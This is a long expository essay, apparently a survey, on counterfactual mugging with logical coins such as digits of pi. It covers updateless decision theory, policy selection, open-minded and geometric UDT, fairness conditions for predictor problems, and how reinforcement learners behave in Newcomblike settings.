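which is positive as long as s is below about 98%. A single fair offer makes up for 49 rigged ones. The suspicion would therefore have to be very strong to justify refusing an isolated request, but it would become strong quickly if the same Omega returned every day with another even digit.

A commenter on the 2012 post argues that the difference is causal. A quantum toss makes the result independent of Omega's motives, but using a digit of pi does not, so in the logical problem the agent has to consider how Omega chose its question. The post's author suggests a world whose laws force Omega to use the millionth digit. The commenter replies that the agent would then need to know where those laws came from, since a second Omega might have designed them with the digit in mind.

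A physical coin can also be unsafe, because a dishonest Omega could toss it repeatedly and approach the agent only after tails. But the agent could insist on a quantum toss after Omega has committed itself, and then Omega's knowledge would make no difference.

A similar safeguard for digits of pi could be to have a quantum device choose which digit to use after Omega has committed to the rules. Nesov remarks that choosing the position at random is perfectly analogous to tossing a coin. If the device picks position 10,001, where the digit is odd, Omega can run the agent's program on position 10,000 instead. The agent can calculate as carefully as she likes and will correctly find an even digit. Omega doesn't have to edit anything or suppose that pi is different, and an agent who refuses to pay when the digit is even gets nothing.

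Choosing the position at random resolves the worries about both selection and method, but only by reintroducing physical randomness. In the purely logical version, the position is fixed and the agent has no idea why Omega chose it.

### When paying is better however the coin lands

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays on tails loses $100, and her willingness to pay would have benefited her only if the coin had landed heads. Leong and cousin_it independently devised a symmetrical version, which Leong calls the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, that avoids this problem. Omega tosses a coin, reports the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on the other result.

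An agent who would pay on both results receives $10,000 and pays $100, so she gains $9,900 either way. An agent who considers only the actual result reasons that the prediction concerns something that didn't happen and that paying can't change it. She therefore refuses on both heads and tails, and always gets $0. In the original mugging, she could at least say that refusing left her better off in the world she was in. Here, ignoring the other result leaves her with less money however the coin lands.

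Leong's logical version replaces the coin with the parity of a digit and has Omega predict what the agent would do if she received the opposite message. Paying again brings $9,900 for either parity. Omega's method also matters less here than in the mugging. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 whether Omega edits her calculation or runs it unaltered, because in the unaltered case the prediction matches what she does. Calculating the digit first doesn't reveal a case where refusing would earn more.

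Leong takes the argument to support paying in the ordinary mugging, both physical and logical. A commenter on his post doubts this, because EDT can also earn the $9,900 if the agent believes that what she does on heads is strongly correlated with what she would do on tails. Someone could therefore pay in the symmetrical game because it makes her richer in the actual world, and still refuse in the mugging, where it doesn't. This objection seems right. The symmetrical game refutes the principle that an agent should ignore what she would have done had the coin landed differently, but it does not show that she should give up money for the sake of a case that never arose.

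In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong changes the stakes so that Omega asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage to anyone it predicted would have refused on the other result. Omega seals its prediction in an envelope before asking. One reader says he would refuse, since his other self does not exist and can't be punished. Leong replies that Omega would have predicted this attitude for the other result, and would punish the reader who does exist. Another reader observes that the change turns a bribe into extortion, which some people would resist on principle, to avoid encouraging it. Leong asks readers to assume that nobody will ever find out and that Omega will never do anything like this again.

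### A mugging without Omega

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that has the same structure as counterfactual mugging but involves no money from imaginary worlds. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability, p, that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at working out how Alice plays.

If Alice draws Low, she would like to show it, because Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. Keeping a Low card secret is like paying Omega, because it costs her 25 cents when she draws Low but saves her 75 cents when she draws High.

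Poker players reason this way without any theory of impossible worlds, and a commenter on Leong's 2020 post recommends the game for that reason. Bob only has to understand Alice's strategy, so there is no need to explain how he takes a counterfactual. Leong replies that in a single round Alice has no reason to hide a Low card unless she thinks Bob is a powerful predictor. He agrees, though, that Bob is always predicting something coherent.

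The commenter replaces the game's physical randomness with logical uncertainty by having a pseudo-random program deal the card, on the assumption that neither player can predict it. Whether Alice can calculate the deal doesn't matter, because she sees her card anyway and still has the same reason to keep a Low card secret. But if Bob can run the program, he knows the card before she decides whether to show it, so keeping it secret gains her nothing. She then loses a dollar on every High card and nothing on every Low one.

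## Can an agent stick to a plan it made before doing the mathematics?

An agent who can't calculate the millionth digit of pi may still be able to write a program that can. Suppose she writes such a program as a successor to act for her, and Omega will offer it the counterfactual mugging with that digit as the coin. As before, Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, gives a reward if the successor would have paid had it been even. The successor will know the digit by the time Omega asks, but the agent has to decide now, without knowing it, whether the successor should pay.

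In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, cousin_it argues that her decision has far-reaching consequences:

1. A good decision theory recommends whatever act the agent would have committed herself to in advance.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor program whose winnings go to its author.
3. The author only has to settle whether the successor pays when Omega asks.
4. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. She gives each parity a probability of one half, so the bet is worth $4,950 and she should take it.
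5. The successor therefore pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even. By step 1, an agent who calculates the digit and then decides for herself should pay too.

UDT agents already weigh physical possibilities by the probabilities they assigned before observing anything. If the argument is sound, they also need a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that stays fixed no matter how much they later calculate. The post calls this startling. A powerful successor may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, yet it would still give up money for the sake of a world in which the digit was different.

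### Testing the steps

Step 1 has exceptions. Commenters point out that a world could punish agents for making commitments, so no strategy is best in every world. One of them still thinks that doing what one would have committed to works much better than the alternatives, even if nobody can prove it is ideal.

Step 1 may also not belong to decision theory at all. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats keeping such plans as a form of cooperation with one's past self, separate from choosing well now. On that view, an agent who never made the plan, or who doesn't care about her past self's plans, has no reason to pay. In the comments on his own post, cousin_it similarly distinguishes the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of what decision theory to follow. The successor argument is a convincing answer to the first question for a programmer who doesn't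 know the digit, but it answers the second only if step 1 is true.

Nesov questioned step 3 when cousin_it first presented the argument. A successor doesn't need a fixed answer, because it can calculate the digit and act on the result. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so any successor that receives the request can infer that the digit is even. The conditional plan therefore reduces to one choice, to pay or to refuse. Nesov at first thought this favoured refusing, and cousin_it briefly agreed that the argument failed before changing his mind.

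Step 4 requires the author to have a credence about the digit that she can bet with. According to cousin_it, the argument may show only that it is weird to represent logical uncertainty by probabilities. This objection does little to weaken the argument. Paying is the better choice for any credence in "odd" above about 1%, so even an author with only a vague opinion about the digit should accept the bet.

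The comparison with 2 + 2 = 4 in step 5 is less alarming once we specify the moment the logical prior comes from. cousin_it suggests the moment when the programmer makes her most general commitment. She already knows then that 2 + 2 = 4, so she has no reason to write a successor that makes sacrifices in case it is false. The digit may later become just as obvious to the successor, but it was a fair gamble when she wrote the program. The drawback of this answer is that the date of the commitment now matters. One commenter suspects that two UDT agents could fail to coordinate merely because they took their priors from different moments.

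### Learning where one is and learning what exists

Nesov's main reply is about what an agent learns from a calculation. A UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When she sees that a box is empty, she learns which of those worlds she may be in. The worlds where the box is full remain in the collection, and her strategy still earns or loses money in them.

A calculator is different because every working calculator in every possible world gives the same parity for the millionth digit of pi. When the agent reads the result, she learns what the worlds in her collection are like, or even which of them belong there. If the digit is even, no world exists in which Omega pays out because it is odd, so a strategy can't earn anything from such a world. Nesov concludes that refusing seems to be the right answer in this puzzle, but he admits that he doesn't know how an agent should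 balance her view before the calculation against her view after it.

A commenter questions the distinction between uncertainty about ordinary facts and uncertainty about mathematics, using the example of a locked safe. The safe contains a note about some ordinary fact, and she can work out the combination by solving a mathematical problem. Her ignorance of the note then feels just like her ignorance of the mathematics. Nesov mostly accepts the similarity, but replies that UDT was designed for uncertainty about one's place among the worlds, and that mathematical uncertainty is different.

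The distinction is clearest for a quantum coin under the many-worlds interpretation, where heads and tails both occur. It is weaker for the deterministic coin in Nesov's original mugging, since someone who knew enough physics could rule out heads, much as someone with a calculator can rule out an odd digit. Nesov can still say that a world with slightly different starting conditions is consistent, while a world with a different value of pi is not. But it isn't obvious why an agent should make sacrifices for worlds that are consistent but don't exist.

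Another commenter proposes that the agent delete the worlds her calculation refutes and pass the shorter list to a fresh copy of her decision procedure, so that each copy works with a fixed list. However, the first copy would still prefer a successor that kept the old list, so the plan and the later choice would still conflict.

### Paperclips, staples and a missed bargain

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), which prompted the successor argument, raises the same conflict between two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has given the paperclip maximiser control of a universe that suits staples better. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given the staple maximiser a universe that suited paperclips better. The paperclip maximiser checks the digit and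 also finds that it is odd.

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in control | Paperclip maximiser | Staple maximiser |
| What the universe can produce | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |
| Paperclips if each agent keeps control | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| Paperclips if each agent hands over control | 0 | 10²⁰ |

The staple maximiser now asks for control. It argues that both of them would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. At that point, swapping would have produced 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips on average, and keeping control only 5 × 10⁹. The figures for staples are the same. But now that the digit is known, the paperclip maximiser would give up 10¹⁰ paperclips and get none in return.

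Wei Dai asks how far this reasoning should go, since one could also imagine the deal the paperclip maximiser would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the staple maximiser is wrong, it is hard to see how agreeing beforehand to swap could be right. One advantage of his version over the mugging is that no Omega has to work out what anyone would do if pi were different. The paperclip maximiser may have to think about that in deciding whether the deal is fair, but Wei Dai regards this as part of solving the problem, not stating it.

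Nesov calls the agent in control the winner and the other the loser. If neither knows its role, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both expect more from mutual generosity than from mutual selfishness. Once they know their roles, the winner gains nothing by giving and the loser has nothing to offer. Nesov is troubled that learning the digit ends the bargain whatever the digit is, and leaves both agents with far less than they had expected.

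The difficulty of sticking to a plan after learning more is not peculiar to mathematics. Before a storm, two farmers may both be willing to sign an agreement to share the damage. After it, the one whose barn is still standing has no selfish reason to sign. An agent who learns that she is the lucky one loses her selfish reason to share the risk, whether she learns it from a weather report, a coin toss or a calculation. It is still disputed whether she should honour an agreement that she would have signed but never did.

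Wei Dai takes the argument further with a version in which Omega describes the setup before revealing the digit and offers the paperclip maximiser a chance to replace her decision theory. She can't yet calculate the digit, so she should choose a theory that will hand over control. She would therefore want to replace, beforehand, any theory under which she would keep control once she knew the digit. Nesov changed his mind several times and finally said he was confused, and Wei Dai replied that he was too.

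One commenter would swap for a reason unrelated to pi. The roles are probably reversed on about half of the many planets where such games take place, and staple maximisers there who reason the same way will make paperclips in return. Nesov thinks this is right only if those other games count, in which case the problem should mention them. The trade is then between agents who all exist, so nobody has to care about an impossible world.

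Wei Dai gives the practical example of two people building an AI together who want different things from it. They could decide how much weight each person's goals get now, when neither knows how efficiently the AI can serve each person's goals, or let the AI work out a bargain later. Weights fixed now will probably look wrong once they find out, but if they wait, they lose the chance to insure each other against the result.

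### How much should the agent know when she makes the plan?

An agent who accepts the successor argument still has to decide which of her states of knowledge to take the logical prior from. Suppose the coin is the first digit of 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even, and pays $9 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. The first digits of powers of two follow Benford's law, which gives small digits more often than large ones, so an odd first digit is about 61% likely.

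| What the agent has worked out | Her credence that the digit is odd | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she treats odd and even alike | 50% | −$0.50 |
| Five of the nine possible first digits are odd | 55.6% | +$0.56 |
| Benford's law applies | 60.9% | +$1.57 |
| The digit is 2 | 0% | −$10.00 |

The agent refuses in both the first row, where she knows too little, and the last, where she knows too much. No rule requires her to make her plan in one of the middle rows.

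A physical coin rarely causes this problem. The agent can learn everything about the game, including the odds, before the toss, and she then learns the result at a definite moment. With a logical coin, the calculations she does to learn how the game works can also bring her closer to knowing the digit.

Logical induction, the method described earlier that treats credences as market prices, makes the problem precise. It produces prices in stages, with more trading and more proven theorems behind each later stage. Early prices can be wild, but the price of a claim about a particular digit eventually settles near $0 or $1. An agent who decides using early prices may not understand that Omega's payment depends on her policy, while an agent who decides using late prices knows the digit. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of a workable way to be updateless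 about logic as one obstacle. The other is how to reason about acts the agent does not take.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* makes the agent updateless about which logical theory describes her world. The post explains that this is the wrong sort of uncertainty, because she needs to be updateless about the results of computations. Any theory that gets basic arithmetic right will give the same value for a given digit of pi.

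### Averaging over a sequence of digits

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski treats the agent's problem as one of a long sequence of muggings that use consecutive digits of pi, and judges each strategy by its average result over the sequence. An agent that always pays gets close to $4,950 per mugging on average, while one that always refuses gets $0. The agent doesn't have to forget the digit, because it can know every digit and still see that paying is the better strategy.

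She switches strategies only when another has a running average that is higher by more than a fixed margin. Demski proves that her long-run average will then come within that margin of the average for the best strategy on her list. The proof assumes that the list is finite, the averages settle down and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade. It also assumes that she already has a reliable theory of what would have happened under a different strategy.

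One participant in the discussion describes the averaging as artificial logical uncertainty, and another compares it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. The agent's decision therefore depends heavily on the choice of sequence. If the sequence contained only the even digits, always paying would average −$100 and the agent would refuse, even though Omega's request would be the same. Demski acknowledges this and compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior. He suggests preferring the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise, but has little hope of finding one that suits every problem.

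### Choosing a policy early and acting late

Later in 2017, Demski proposed a more direct method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs her logical market for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, a program that turns later prices into an act. She then runs the market for much longer and follows the policy. She might, for instance, choose the policy at stage log(n) of the market and act at stage n.

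In the mugging, the early market can't predict the digit, so paying is the better policy by its estimates, and the agent still follows this policy after the late market has worked out the digit. The method also handles the problem in which an agent simulates her predictor and gets only $1,000. If she chooses her policy before she knows the forecast, and the predictor is powerful enough to follow that choice, then choosing to take one box gets the box filled. If the predictor fills the box for anyone it predicts is at least 95% likely to take one box, she can choose to do so with a probability just above 95%, which adds nearly $50 on average. To randomize, she can use a calculation whose result her early market can't predict.

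The method's weak point is choosing the stage at which the agent sets her policy. An earlier stage lets her treat digits that are easier to compute as coin flips, but also makes her more likely to choose a foolish policy. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principle for choosing the stage. A commenter says that an agent who ignores too much mathematics may surrender control to beings that don't exist, while one who ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding stages, so that the agent first decides how to decide, but she must still make the first of these decisions at some earliest stage.

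An agent that chooses its policy at a very early stage of its reasoning can sometimes still be too late. Demski imagines a creator who switches on an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them leaves the agent worse off, but it is better than never existing. The agent has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists. If its axioms already describe it as a running program, it will see no reason to plant anything.

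At the early stage, the agent must also judge how hard the digit is to work out. If she can find only short proofs, she usually can't prove that the digit's value has no short proof, so she can't rule out finding one while she plans. A logical market has an advantage here because it can learn from experience that digits of this kind are hard to predict.

Demski thinks the method also fails a problem called Troll Bridge. To learn what untried policies do, the agent occasionally picks one in a way that her early market can't predict. A troll blows up a bridge if she crosses it in one of these trials, but not if she crosses deliberately. If she could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, she would cross only in a trial, so crossing would indeed lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement. She therefore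 proves that crossing leads to an explosion and stays away from a bridge she could have crossed safely. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays the proof. Demski presents this as a sketch he had not checked in detail.

Policy selection succeeds in two kinds of cases. When the agent simulates her predictor, ignoring the forecast makes her richer in her actual situation, which Demski calls an "all-upside" case. The mugging is a "mixed-upside" case: the gain goes to a version of her that she no longer believes is real, and whether the policy is worthwhile depends on her prior.

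The symmetrical game in which Omega asks for $100 on either parity is all-upside, since paying brings $9,900 whatever the digit is. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each parity was, and she would make the same choice from any of the three rows that precede the calculation in the table for 2^65,536. The exact moment of planning determines whether she should pay only in mixed-upside cases, such as the mugging and the paperclip bargain. An agent could therefore be updateless in all-upside cases without settling which moment to plan from in mixed ones. But she would still have reason to write a successor that behaved differently from her in the mixed cases.

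### An agent that has to learn

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent who adopts an updateless policy, then becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed her mind if she had thought of it in time. They let her revise her prior to include that possibility and reconsider the policy using the revised prior. A commenter on a later post, who helped develop the proposal, adds that the agent could also revise her prior after reflecting on how priors should be set. Neither kind of revision obviously covers a digit of pi, since she knew all along that it could be odd or even and just hadn't calculated it.

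In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski argues that agents sometimes need to give up old uncertainty of that sort too. In his example, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent who would have kept paying on tails. A UDT agent pays forever because its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they will have paid $10,000, and even more foolish if the coin is a digit of pi.

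He thinks a broader fault causes this. Suppose the agent's prior gave even odds to living on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of refusing muggings on Earth. If the reward were worth more than $4,950, she would refuse Omega on Earth, even after a lifetime with no sign of Lizard World, because under UDT she never discards the possibility. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world she didn't design, but a broad prior will contain many such distractions.

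Demski's remedy, which he calls Eventual Learning, is to update the prior on evidence after a delay. At time t, the agent uses UDT with the beliefs she had at an earlier time f(t), which may lag far behind t but must grow without limit. Suppose the lag is ten years. She will pay the weekly Omega about 520 times, or $52,000, and then stop. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, she will keep paying, because every toss is recent. She will also pay if Omega uses a digit of pi that she calculated this morning, but not if it uses 2 + 2 = 4, which she learned as a child.

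This matches many people's intuitions, but it is strange for the decision to depend on when the agent learned the digit. An agent who happened to calculate it eleven years ago would refuse to pay, while one who put it off until today would pay. The successor argument also applies here, since an agent who has not yet learned the digit would rather write a successor that never stops paying.

Demski raises this objection himself in an imagined dialogue. He answers that nobody has proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged, and that ignorance might well lead an agent with a poor prior to rewrite herself. His better argument is that if people had narrowed down their own prior to two candidates and built an AI to act on it, they would want the AI to find out which was right rather than average the two forever. This is a good reason to update on some things, but it has little force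 in the weekly mugging, where the agent was right to consider the coin fair and still thinks so. Demski does not claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality.

One reply to the post suggests a simpler division: the agent keeps her prior about physics but learns about logic. She would then pay when the problem uses a physical coin and refuse when it uses a digit of pi, as Nesov's reply also suggests. The commenter expects a formal version of this view to imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet shown that it does.

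### Bargaining between hypotheses

The 2024 post also suggests treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Suppose she has $500 and Omega will visit five times. She maximises the product of her final wealth in the two cases, rather than the sum of her winnings.

| Times she agrees to pay | Wealth if the coin favours her | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
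| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses, whereas under UDT she would pay all five times. This result depends on measuring each side's gain from a wealth of $0. If the side that pays could refuse to bargain and keep its $500, it would have no reason to agree to even one payment, and Demski concedes that the other side has nothing to offer it.

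His later post, *Geometric UDT* (2025), uses the walk-away version. If bargaining between the hypotheses fails, the agent updates on what she learns. Otherwise, she considers the policies that do at least as well as updating under every hypothesis, and chooses the one with the largest product of gains across hypotheses.

Demski's main example is an AI whose designers don't know whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives each an even chance and will find out within seconds. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Now suppose that, whichever they value, they care about it equally in both possible universes. On average, making rainbows in both is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, making puppies in both is worth 90, and giving each universe what its people want is worth 95. A UDT agent therefore makes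 rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. A Geometric UDT agent starts from the policy worth 95. Any change that increased the value under one hypothesis would reduce it under the other, so the agent still gives each universe what its people want.

A commenter objects that if people really care equally about both universes, rainbows are the right answer because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replies that the even odds describe uncertainty about what people value, and that rainbows everywhere would be a catastrophe if they value puppies. He also identifies a technical weakness that arises when two hypotheses about values rank outcomes in exactly opposite orders. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product of gains can never rise above zero, and the agent has no reason to accept changes that would be improvements under every other hypothesis.

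If "odd" and "even" are the two hypotheses, Geometric UDT recommends refusing in a single mugging, because paying leaves the agent $100 poorer under "even". The paperclip maximiser keeps control for the same reason. But if a second Omega offers the reverse deal on the same digit, asking for $100 if it is odd and paying $10,000 if it is even, the agent should agree to pay both, since it then gains $9,900 under either hypothesis.

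The reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim of this work as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Geometric UDT does this by accepting only bargains from which no hypothesis loses. The programmer in the successor argument would still prefer a successor that pays in a single mugging. Before she knows the digit, that successor is worth $4,950 to her, and one that follows Geometric UDT is worth nothing.

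## What must a problem specify before it can compare decision theories?

People often compare decision theories by asking whose followers end up richer, but the answer can depend on a detail that the problem never mentions. In Ahmed's problem about Death and the merchant, an undecided CDT agent does better than an EDT agent if Death can foresee neither the tie-break nor the merchant's coin, but worse if he can foresee only the tie-break. The problem must therefore specify what Death can foresee before we can say which theory does better.

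Even a stated accuracy can mean several things. Neal discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's complaint that "highly accurate" may describe only the predictor's overall record. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time, but it leaves the opaque box empty for everyone, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal's remedy is to state the accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers.

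He finds a different gap in a game-show version of the problem. An oracle with a 99% record asks the contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty. EDT and CDT then agree, despite the oracle's record.

### A checklist and a table

A problem with a predictor should answer these questions before anyone uses it to rank theories:

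1. **What can the predictor observe and calculate?** A distant digit of pi hides the agent's choice from some predictors and not from others. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* adds that a predictor with an agent's full source code will probably still not know exactly what the agent has observed, because of random noise.
2. **How does the predictor treat agents who randomise?** It may bet on the likelier act, match the agent's odds or penalise randomising.
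3. **How often is it wrong about each kind of agent, and why?** It may lack facts, lack computing time or randomise.
4. **If the coin is a mathematical fact, how does the predictor work out what the agent would have done had the fact been different?** It may send her a false message, run her program unaltered or edit her calculation.
5. **What has the agent already worked out, and could she have bound herself earlier?**
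6. **Whose winnings count?** The comparison could cover everyone who follows a theory, or only those who reach a certain point in the story.

The table applies the four theories to three problems. The predictor in Newcomb's problem bets on the more likely act, the agent can bind herself to a device, and Death is infallible. In the mugging, she cares only about money in her own branch of the universe. "Disputed" means that philosophers disagree about what the theory recommends, and "undefined" means that something needed for an answer is missing.

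| Problem and source of uncertainty | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, with a quantum device | Both boxes | One-box with probability just above 0.5 (best value undefined) | As EDT | As EDT |
| Newcomb, with digits of pi that the predictor can calculate | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Death, with a quantum coin for a small fee | Refuse the coin (disputed) | Buy it | Buy it | Buy it |
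| Death, with a coin that he can calculate | Refuse the coin | Refuse it | Refuse it | Refuse it |
| Mugging, after a quantum coin lands tails | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Undefined until we know whether she still gives heads any weight | Pay |
| Mugging, after she calculates an even digit | Refuse, unless she may be an edited copy | As CDT | Undefined without a rule for "if the digit were odd" | Undefined until we know Omega's method, then disputed |

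*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) derives EDT's verdict on the Death problem from a formal model in which the coin costs nothing to use. The agent should still use the coin if Death can toss one too.

In the first two problems, replacing the quantum source with a calculation changes what EDT, FDT and UDT recommend, but their recommendations remain clear. In the mugging, the same replacement leaves two theories without a definite answer. UDT's answer also depends on when the agent chose her policy. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes this as a trade-off between letting later acts depend on new information and not letting them.

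### Does the problem reward choices or ways of reasoning?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in problems they call fair, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. A problem is unfair if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or rewards people for what they would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will predictably take one box, whatever her reasons.

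Yudkowsky and Soares could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory, but they admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet the FDT agent always suffers it and a CDT agent may escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent, but they have no general method for finding such counterpart games.

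*Fair problem class*, an Alignment Forum reference entry, allows payoffs to depend on an agent's policy as well as her choice. This matters for agents who randomise, because a 75% probability of one-boxing is a property of a policy, not of any single act. A predictor that leaves the box empty for everyone whose probability of one-boxing is strictly between 0 and 1 passes the entry's test, because it treats agents with the same policy alike. Nozick's ban on "consciously" randomising fails the test. Two agents might both one-box with probability 0.75, one because she uses a quantum device and the other because of noise in her brain that she is unaware of. Their policies are identical, but the ban applies only to the first.

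Payment by probability, in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes, passes more easily. It treats both of these agents alike and doesn't single anyone out for randomising. The average payoff is also the same whether or not the randomness is physical. Suppose the agent takes both boxes only if two distant digits of pi are both odd. If the predictor can't calculate the digits, it fills the box with probability 0.75, and she expects $750,250. If it can, it regards her choice as certain, and she still expects $750,250. If the predictor instead bet on the likelier act, she would average $250,000 less when it could calculate the digits than when it couldn't. A problem that pays by probability can therefore compare EDT with CDT without first settling whether the predictor can calculate the digits.

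The test is harder to satisfy in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. If Omega edits the agent's calculation, agents who always behave alike may receive different amounts, so that version seems unfair by FDT defenders' own standard. The version in which a quantum device picks the digit passes the test because Omega doesn't have to edit anything.

Predictors with limited computing power are hard to classify, because they may leave the box empty for a one-boxer whose reasoning they can't follow. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that an agent can help weak predictors by committing to a policy after very little calculation. But if she needs to commit this early to get the money, her payoff depends on how she reasons as well as on what she does.

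### Are the riches reserved for the irrational?

A defender of CDT can accept that Newcomb's problem is fair and still deny that one-boxers' wealth shows that they chose well. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), the physicist Eric Cavalcanti quotes the philosopher David Lewis's version of this reply, which is that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Schwarz likewise holds that two-boxing is rational even though most people who do it leave with $1,000. Comparing average winnings means comparing people who faced a full box with people who faced an empty one, and in either situation taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.

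Yudkowsky and Soares respond that Lewis's remark assumes what it should prove, since the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational. They accept such a reply for a predictor that rewards only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, because choosing that way does badly almost everywhere else. Their response shows that Lewis's remark is no independent argument for CDT, but not that average winnings are the right measure. If the problem is fair, an agent with a different disposition would have found the million. A CDT defender agrees, and before the prediction she would gladly have bound herself to take one box, but she denies that this settles what to do afterwards.

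Comparing decision theories by how much money agents end up with also requires specifying which agents to count. In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. EDT recommends paying, because among people who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying can't remove termites.

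Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Among people who receive a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. Among all homeowners, payers lose an average of

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990,

and refusers lose $10,000. EDT wins the first comparison and loses the second. The second seems the better test of a policy of paying, since the first leaves out everyone whose policy kept the letter away. But choosing it means judging agents from before the letter arrived, which is close to what UDT recommends in general.

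In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment doubts that either CDT or EDT is right in every case. He thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, so he proposes a new account to handle both kinds of example.

### Agents that learn from their winnings

An agent could try different acts and repeat the ones that get good results, instead of reasoning from a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what such an agent learns when its environment responds to how likely it is to choose each act.

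The standard model of a learning agent is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine the chances of each reward and next state. In a Newcomblike decision process, these chances can also depend directly on the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, other drivers can't tell which it picked, and careful days may look better than aggressive ones. If the car is always careful and drivers learn this, they may cut in front of it, which will make its journeys longer.

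In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability q, the agent's own probability of one-boxing, and the transparent box holds 5. This is payment by probability. The average rewards are:

- 10q for taking one box,
- 5 + 10q for taking both,
- 5 + 5q for the policy as a whole.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which yields 10. But at any fixed q, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one.

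Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is optimal given that the agent is following that policy. In their Newcomb problem, only always taking both boxes is ratifiable. A learner that keeps trying both actions can't settle on one-boxing, because two-boxing gives a higher reward each time it is tried. If the learner settles, it settles on two-boxing and earns 5. An agent that stops experimenting could remain a one-boxer, but only because it never discovers that two-boxing gives a higher reward under its current policy.

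The result depends on the second question in the checklist. If the predictor instead forecasts each act and is right 90% of the time, one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 6, so the same learner comes to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with their source code can work out the probabilities. This assumes the predictor doesn't have the seed. With the seed, it could calculate each act, and the learner would again do better by taking one box.

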